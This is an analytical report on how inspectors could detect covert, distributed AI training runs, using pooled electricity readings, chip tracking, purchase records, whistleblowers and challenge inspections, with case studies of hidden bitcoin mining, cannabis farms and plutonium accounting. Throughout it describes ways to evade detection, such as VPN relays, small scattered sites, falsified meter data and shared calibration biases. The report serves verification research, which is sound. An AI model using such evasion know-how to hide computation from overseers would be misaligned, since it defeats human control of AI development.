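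The ministry gave no figures for power, but it can be roughly estimated from the losses. At an assumed price of 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the miners took about 10 terawatt-hours. That averages about 200 megawatts over those 68 months, or 20 times the power of the example run. Each of the premises would have drawn about 84 kilowatts if it operated for one year, or 28 kilowatts for three. The sites were therefore probably similar in size to those in the 100-site and 500-site versions of the example run.

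According to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025), investigators search for hidden bitcoin miners by flying drones over rows of shops and abandoned houses to detect unexpected heat, while police carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Residents also report strange noises. In some cases, officers found that miners were playing recorded birdsong to cover the noise of the machines.

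Tenaga Nasional uses a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants to guide its inspections. It has installed smart meters and is trying out meters on the transformers that supply local customers, as BC Hydro did. The public reports do not break down the 13,827 premises by how investigators found them, so it is unclear from these reports how much the drones or the new meters contributed. The reports also do not include the number of buildings that were wrongly suspected.

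The drones show that heat sensing can be useful at close range for sites of this size. A satellite pixel 100 meters wide averages a shop with its surroundings, but a drone can pick out a single wall or vent. Heat is also unusually informative in an abandoned house, where the expected power use is zero. A covert AI site behind a working bakery would stand out much less because the bakery gives off heat of its own.

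The figures cover only theft, so the 13,827 doesn't include miners who pay their electricity bills. *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* reports that Malaysia has no specific law on cryptocurrency mining and that the offenses are tampering with or bypassing a meter. A developer that can afford 10,000 H100s can also afford the electricity, so the Malaysian search is a poor guide to how often an inspector would find covert AI sites that pay their bills.

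### Bitcoin mining in China after the ban

China, then the center of the industry, banned mining in June 2021, even for miners who paid for their electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated that China had more than 65% of the world's bitcoin computing power in April 2020 and 46% in April 2021, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog.

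The later estimates come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). They give computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

| Period | China's estimated share | China's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | not given |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 EH/s |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | 30.47 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | about 40 EH/s |

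The last value in the table follows from the share and the network's total. By this report's own calculation, 40 EH/s would draw about 1,200 megawatts even if every miner used the most efficient machines of the time, which needed roughly 30 joules per trillion guesses. That is as much power as 120 example runs would draw, and mining was illegal in the country. The researchers name off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites as major reasons miners could keep operating.

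The zero figure for July and August was almost certainly wrong. The researchers doubt that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month, and think it more likely that many kept mining through the summer while disguising their location.

Such a mistake is possible because the estimates are based on internet connections rather than power or heat readings. Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its members' computing power and shares the rewards. Several large pools told the researchers which countries their members appeared to connect from. A miner who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay appears to be wherever the relay is. In the estimates, Germany and Ireland together had about 5% of the world's mining power, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

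The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers the effect moderate in normal times, because a distant relay delays a miner's messages and costs it money, but makes an exception for sudden shocks such as the ban. This exception is a problem for inspectors, who most need an accurate estimate when a new rule takes effect.

Anyone can also estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing power from how quickly it finds answers. The total fell to 57 EH/s in late June 2021 and had nearly returned to its earlier level by December, at 194 EH/s. The ban's effect was therefore visible immediately, and only the miners' new locations were uncertain. AI has no comparable public total that rises when somebody trains a model in secret. The sites in a split run exchange data over the internet, but only with each other, and nothing like a mining pool reports their locations.

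### Accounting for plutonium at a reprocessing plant

Nuclear inspectors have the most experience with small losses inside large totals. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium from it. The operator measures the plutonium that enters in solution, the product that leaves in sealed cans, the waste, and the stock still in the tanks. The material unaccounted for is

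opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

Errors in measuring tank volumes, the plutonium concentration of samples and the residue left in pipes can together amount to about 1% of the plant's throughput. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian plants, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one nuclear weapon.

Suppose a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year. A 1% error is then 80 kilograms, ten times the amount needed for a weapon. An 8-kilogram theft would have a d′ of 0.1, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% the annual balance would detect it 1.3% of the time. The loss would have to reach about 320 kilograms for the chance of detection to be 95%. These are original calculations for an assumed plant.

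Drawing up a balance every month helps detect a sudden theft. If the error is still 1%, it amounts to only 6.7 kilograms, and an 8-kilogram loss within that month has a d′ of 1.2 and a 13% chance of detection. Monthly balances help less with a theft spread over the year, because less than a kilogram goes missing each month. Adding the months together, as the Karlsruhe statisticians recommended, doesn't remove a calibration error that makes every month's input look 1% too high.

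Inspectors therefore supplement the material balance with "containment and surveillance", which includes monitoring the routes by which material could leave. A reprocessing plant has thick concrete walls and only a few such routes for plutonium. Inspectors check the building against its design, put tamper-evident seals on containers and hatches, and install cameras and radiation detectors along the routes. At large plants, they are present during operation and take their own samples instead of trusting the operator's.

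Seals and cameras are useful because the errors that affect them differ from those in the material accounts. A camera can't measure the weight of plutonium, but its recordings are unaffected by a badly calibrated scale. If 20 kilograms seem to be missing and every seal and recording is in order, a measurement error is likely. If a seal has also been broken, the inspectors will measure again and search for the material.

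An inspector looking for covert AI sites has a much harder job than a nuclear inspector, who knows where the plant is and whose entry the operator has agreed to. Nobody can put cameras on every exit of a million businesses. Chips are more like plutonium than electricity is, because they come from a few factories and can be counted, whereas anyone with a connection can get power.

Nuclear accounting also does little to reveal a plant that nobody has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program while the IAEA was inspecting its declared nuclear material. The accounts for that material had not revealed the program. Covert AI sites pose the same problem because the task is to find the site as well as check what happens there.

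### Which methods found the hidden activity

| Search | Main evidence | What it achieved | Main difference from a split training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, growers who paid | Alarm on each home's electricity use, then records and visits | Thousands of inspections, about a third or more without signs of growing | Homes vary less than businesses, and each farm was complete in itself |
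| British Columbia, growers who stole | Local totals compared with customer meters | Over 80% less theft, by the utility's estimate | A site that pays leaves no gap |
| Malaysia | Theft detection, heat, inspections and tips | 13,827 premises in under six years | The count leaves out miners who paid |
| China | Miners' apparent internet locations | A rough national share, without addresses | Pools see their members' connections |
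| Reprocessing plants | Totals, with seals, cameras and inspectors | Limits on what could leave a declared plant unnoticed | The plant's location is known |

Alarms on individual sites led to growers who paid for their power, but only after much additional checking. Surrey's trial began with tips, and tips are still part of the search in Malaysia. In both places, people noticed things other than the buildings' power use, such as noise, smell or a deserted appearance. Neighbors would have less to report about a quiet room with 20 chips.

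Totals were useful where an inspector could measure the same thing twice, as with electricity entering a street or plutonium entering a plant. Nobody in these cases detected a hidden activity by summing the differences between readings and forecasts across a whole region, as the plain sum of residuals would require. The cases therefore support local balances and individual alarms, but the pooled test remains untried on paying customers.

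These searches also involved many separate operations. Closing one cannabis farm seldom led inspectors to hundreds of others, because different people owned them. The sites in a split training run belong to one project and share software, suppliers and a network, so confirming one site helps an investigator much more. However, inspectors looking for growers make some progress with every farm they close, while an inspector looking for one training run may find nothing.

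### Sites that nobody found

Every count of hidden sites leaves out those the search missed, so success is hard to judge. Surrey may have found 82 cannabis farms instead of 445 because there were fewer farms, because they were smaller, or because more of them stole their power. Malaysia's total depends on how hard investigators looked as well as on how many miners there were. China's recorded zero came when mining had probably just become harder to see.

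Estimates of the total number of cannabis farms in British Columbia vary widely. Garis cites a 2004 study by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, that put the number between 7,000 and 17,550. The police used a figure of 20,000. The same number of closed farms would make the search almost three times as effective under the lowest figure as under the highest.

The bias also affects what inspectors learn about covert sites. If they have found only miners who stole electricity, a detection program built from those cases will look for theft. It may miss every miner who pays for electricity, but its hit rate will seem high when inspectors test it on the known sites.

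Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many sites remain undiscovered. Suppose tips lead to 200 covert sites, meter readings lead to 150, and 30 are on both lists. The meter readings have then revealed 15% of the sites known from tips. If they reveal the same share of all sites, there are about 1,000 sites, of which 680 are still unknown. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if both searches miss the same sites. For example, tips and transformer meters would both miss a quiet miner who pays for electricity.

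Random visits avoid that problem but take many inspections when covert sites are rare. With 500 covert sites among a million customers, inspectors would have to visit about 6,000 at random for a 95% chance of reaching at least one.

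## What pooled readings can contribute to compute monitoring

Power readings could greatly reduce the number of visits an inspector needs to find a covert site. Their value depends first on whether the inspector can get and trust them, and then on what other evidence is available. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

### Who holds the readings

Electricity companies own most meters and keep the readings, mainly for billing. The number of companies an inspector must deal with varies by country. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, although a shared database stores 15-minute readings from the largest ones in Texas. Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, runs a single national database. In China, two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, supply nearly every customer. Pooling readings there would be technically simple, but the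 data belongs to the government, which a foreign inspector might suspect.

A foreign inspector can obtain much less without consent. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a country could monitor another's energy use by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using devices that measure activity on the grid. Pooling would need more than a single stolen file, because the inspector has to follow each customer's readings before and during the run. The inspector could use thermal satellite images and published national electricity totals without permission, but neither would reveal the 500-site version of the example run.

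### False and missing readings

A government that supplies its own data can also falsify it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticizes a proposed US–China agreement, arguing that its members would still have to trust each other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. They would also have to trust each other's meter readings, and a government could hide the example run by falsifying a very small part of them. The run accounts for 0.14% of the roughly 7,200 megawatts that the assumed region's customers draw.

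Inspectors could check the supplied readings against their own meters on the feeders, much as BC Hydro did when it looked for stolen power. On a 5-megawatt feeder where the inspector knows the losses to within 1% of the load, deleting 20 kW from a customer's record leaves a gap with a d′ of 0.4 on one day. Adding up the gaps on all feeders would reveal 10 missing megawatts only if the inspector knew the region's losses to within 5 megawatts. Since losses are about 5% of the load, the inspector would have to know them to about one part in 70. This is difficult, but much easier than predicting the whole load to one part in 1,400, as the plain sum requires. Installing meters on another country's feeders would also require its agreement.

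A site that generates all its own electricity doesn't appear in the utility's readings but may appear in a gas company's. A gas generator that supplies 20 kW of electricity burns 50 to 57 kW of fuel, so the shift at the gas meter is about two and a half times as large. An inspector could pool gas readings in the same way, although heating makes gas use hard to predict in winter. If the fuel arrives by truck, there are invoices but no regular readings.

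### What privacy law allows

Two court cases set out much of the US law on heat and power readings. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon from the street to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. They used the image, along with tips and utility bills, to get a search warrant. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search and required a warrant, because the public did not generally use such devices and the scan revealed details of a home that the agents could otherwise have learned only by entering it.

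The second case concerned smart meters in Naperville, Illinois, where the city owns the utility. The city recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes and kept the readings for up to three years. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that this was a search, since the readings show what people do at home, but a reasonable one, because the city wanted to modernize its grid and wasn't looking for crimes. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easily available to the police.

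Both conditions matter for pooled detection. A compute inspector would look for violations in data that utilities collected for another purpose, and the timing test needs readings every minute, 15 times as often as in Naperville.

Businesses have less protection from searches than homes, and most sites with 20 chips would be on business premises, because few homes have a large enough electricity supply. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court let environmental regulators photograph a chemical plant from an airplane without a warrant, though it suggested that using satellite technology unavailable to the public might require one. An agency usually needs a warrant to enter a business against the owner's wishes. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), it can get one without evidence of a particular violation by showing that it chose the business under a neutral general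 plan. A fixed rule that ranks customers by their residuals might count as such a plan, but no court appears to have considered one.

Utilities could avoid part of the privacy problem by releasing only totals and counts, especially if a judge had to approve any request for addresses. But the inspector would have to trust the utilities' calculations.

### What current rules require

No law or agreement in force appears to require anyone to pool power or heat readings to detect AI training. The EU and California laws rely on developers to count their own computation. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will.

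The closest existing rule, in EU energy law, requires data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use once a year. The covert sites in the 500-site version of the example run are 25 times too small for this rule. An annual total would also be of little use for detecting a 90-day run, even if the developer reported it honestly.

### The place of power readings in verification proposals

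The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Researchers who have proposed ways to verify an AI agreement disagree about how useful power readings can be.

Wasil and colleagues, who are among the more hopeful, argue that an inspector who can measure the energy reaching a data center should be able to convert it into an approximate number of FLOP. In the example run, one kilowatt-hour corresponds to about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. This figure depends on the type of chip and how heavily it is used, and it is useful only if the inspector knows that the energy went to chips. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that coarse readings may reveal only large violations, and that spreading computation across smaller sites limits such methods.

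In *Are you secretly training AI?*, a four-week course project from 2024, Cankaya argues that a developer might mask any one physical sign of training but that several signs together make detection feasible at scale. The project is theoretical and presents no data. Cankaya recommends monitoring large training operations rather than all AI development, so the claim of feasibility doesn't cover training on a few chips.

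In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training lets many data centers act as one and partly because few companies make the chips. They think it would be difficult to tell from power use what chips are doing when a government is trying to hide it. Identifying the work might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the power use of known jobs for comparison.

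*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, each intended to work on its own if fully built. Power meters belong to the layer of sensors inside known data centers. Another layer uses security features in the chips, and a third uses devices that read the traffic between chips. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Satellite images only supplement these layers. Baker and colleagues say states would also have to rule out large, decentralized collections of chips, and they expect all three human layers to help with that.

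Rahman holds that sites below the monitoring limit escape thermal and electrical detection, which would leave enforcement to network monitoring and inspections in person.

In all these proposals, each power reading covers a single facility. Rahman's claim doesn't account for pooling customers' histories, although shared errors and loads that resemble training cancel much of the benefit of pooling. At best, pooling could therefore achieve less than Wasil and colleagues hope for from energy monitoring, but more than Rahman's claim implies.

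### Chip and purchasing records

Unlike meters, chip records can show whether enough chips are missing for a hidden run to be possible. Scher and Thiergart propose first locating the existing chips through declarations and inspections, and then tracking them. Inspectors could count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, the time a chip takes to respond to servers around the world could show roughly where it is. Each chip would sign its responses with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

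The existing gaps are large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, enough for 66 example runs. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The smuggling took place under export controls, which restrict sales but don't require owners to show where their chips are. A treaty with inspections might do better, but inspectors would first have to find these chips.

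Purchasing records sometimes reveal quantities of chips too small to find in a regional electricity total. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a research nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million. That is fewer chips than three sites would use in the 500-site version of the example run. However, a developer running a secret project would try not to leave such contracts behind.

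Wasil and colleagues also propose searching customs data for regions that import far more chips than their declared facilities need, and having banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware. The example run's chips cost about $310 million in total, at about $31,000 each. That is about $625,000 per site if they are spread over 500 sites, an ordinary sum for a medium-sized business. Banks would probably need to add up purchases by different companies, just as an inspector has to add up readings from different meters.

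### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

A split run also needs people to install and repair the equipment. If 100 people know enough to report the run and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. With 20 such people, it is 33%. A technician who visits one site may not know what the chips are for, so the number of people who could report the run may be much smaller than the number who work on it.

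Rewards for whistleblowers could raise the 2%. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people received $83 million for reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customer funds. MIRI's proposed treaty would also offer incentives and legal protection to researchers who report secret projects. Baker and colleagues say such programs are simple and ready to use, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

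Meters produce a reading every day, whether or not anyone is willing to risk talking to inspectors. Inspectors can't schedule a tip from a whistleblower, and a government can punish people who talk. But a whistleblower can name an address and say what is there, which no power reading can do.

An inspector who has an address still needs permission to enter. MIRI's proposal would let the United States and China carry out "challenge inspections", either at random or at places where one of them suspects a split run. One confirmed site might contain evidence that links it to the others. MIRI lists these inspections, whistleblowers and the initial tracking of chips as ways to discover a secret network, but not power readings.

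Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to request challenge inspections since 1997, but none is known to have done so. One reason may be that an unsuccessful inspection embarrasses the country that asked for it. A pooled reading could make a request easier to justify, but only if both countries had agreed in advance on how to calculate the reading.

### How much computing could stay hidden

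In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips and slow down AI development. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its part competently.

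*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives the supplement's median as roughly 0.5%. The discussion of the other post puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. If both figures refer to the same date, 1.5 million is 0.5% of a world total of about 300 million H100-equivalents, many times today's number.

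Other accounts of the plan give similar figures. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the forecasters expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centers are hard to hide and manufacturers keep customer records. Rodriguez and Cox write that the plan relies on about 99% of AI computing power being in large data centers that governments can declare. These are judgments about a treaty that doesn't exist, and the AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

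If inspectors traced an optimistic 98.5% of 300 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 4.5 million would be enough for 450 runs the size of the example. To rule out a single one from chip records, they would have to account for 99.997% of the total. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* notes more generally that inspectors must account for a larger share as the world builds more chips.

National electricity totals would not fill this gap, even for a project of the median size. Such a project's 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw 1,500 megawatts at 1 kW each, although newer chips would need less. China uses roughly 10,000 TWh of electricity a year, an average of about 1.1 million megawatts. Even if an inspector could predict that average to within 1%, the project would have a d′ of only 0.13.

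A project that large would probably not use tiny sites, though. With 20 chips per site, it would need 75,000 sites and many landlords and technicians. Larger sites would involve fewer people, but their power use would be easier to detect.

### Combining a pooled reading with a gap in chip records

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance of a covert run in a region. The inspector then gets a high pooled reading, which is ten times more likely if there is a run than if there isn't. The odds of a run rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. If the chip records for the same region also have a gap that is ten times more likely under a covert run, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 100:99, or about 50%.

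The result depends heavily on that independence. A boom in lawful AI businesses, for example, could raise electricity use above the forecast and also leave the chip records out of date. Suppose each sign appears in 50% of regions with a covert run and in 5% of regions without one, and both appear in 25% of regions with a run. The next table shows the effect of varying how often both appear in regions without a run.

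| Regions without a run that show both signs | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (independent) | 100 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 34% |
| 1% | 25 | 20% |
| 2.5% | 10 | 9% |

In the last row, half of the innocent regions with a high reading also have a gap in their chip records. That is the same proportion as in regions with a run, so finding a gap after a high reading doesn't make a run more likely. An inspector can't tell from one region which row applies. They would need records from many regions, gathered when a covert run was unlikely, to see how often both signs appear together for lawful reasons.

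A pooled reading that is ten times likelier with a covert run than without one may also be hard to obtain. On day nine, about 1,350 customers would be expected above 3σ without a run, and the example run adds about 250. If the inspector's estimate of the ordinary count has a standard deviation of 10%, about a third of such runs would give a likelihood ratio of at least 10. If the standard deviation is 30%, almost none would. For the sum, a lasting prediction error of only 5 megawatts would mean that at most 44% of runs reach that ratio.

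A low reading is weaker evidence against a covert training run than a high reading is for one. If the chance of a high reading is 50% in a region with a run and 5% in a region without one, a reading that isn't high lowers the probability of a run from 1% to about 0.5%, which isn't enough to rule one out.

### Proof, trigger or check

An inspector could use pooled readings as the only proof of a violation, as a reason to inspect, or as a check on declared sites. They are least suited to being the only proof. Raising the probability of a run from 1% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. Even with the 5-megawatt error, which is smaller than forecasters achieve, the sum would produce a ratio that high for only about 0.3% of runs like the example. Even then, the inspector could not name the developer or show that the extra electricity went to AI. An accused government could reasonably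 attribute the increase to ordinary causes, such as a few thousand businesses buying freezers.

A pooled reading used to trigger inspections only has to show where a visit is worthwhile. If 2.4% of the customers on a list have covert sites, 122 visits give a 95% chance of reaching at least one. This assumes that a covert training run exists, and the next table accounts for the chance that none does.

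| Evidence about the region | Probability of a run | Average number of visits for each run found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 12,800 |
| A high pooled reading | 9% | 1,400 |
| A high reading and an independent gap in chip records | 50% | 260 |

In this example, pooling cuts the work by a factor of about nine, and chip records cut it by a further factor of more than five. Nearly all the businesses visited would still be innocent, so the visits would have to be brief and free, unlike those in Mission, British Columbia.

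Inspectors should also expect to visit some regions where the pooled reading is low. If only high readings triggered inspections, inspectors would miss any training run that didn't produce one, and nobody would learn how often this happens.

Power readings are most accurate at declared sites, where inspectors know which loads are chips and can install meters. Baker and colleagues propose using them for compute accounting, in which a data center lists its jobs and inspectors check that these add up to the computing its power use implies. The example run needs 21.6 million chip-hours (10,000 chips for 90 days). A declared data center with 100,000 H100s has ten times that many over the same period, so it could complete the run if inspectors left 10% of its chip-hours unexplained.

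A 1% meter error is small enough for this purpose, but converting power into computation is less precise. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's expected power use as an unsolved research problem. Pooling results from many data centers reduces the error only if the errors differ between sites. If inspectors use the same formula everywhere and it overstates the power of lawful jobs by 2%, a developer could hide 2% of the computing at every site, and pooling more sites would not reveal it.

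Metering declared data centers also helps the search for undeclared ones. An inspector with their actual readings could subtract their use from the regional total and avoid forecast errors as large as PJM's in Virginia. The remaining error would come from ordinary businesses, most of which are too small to fall under any declaration rule.
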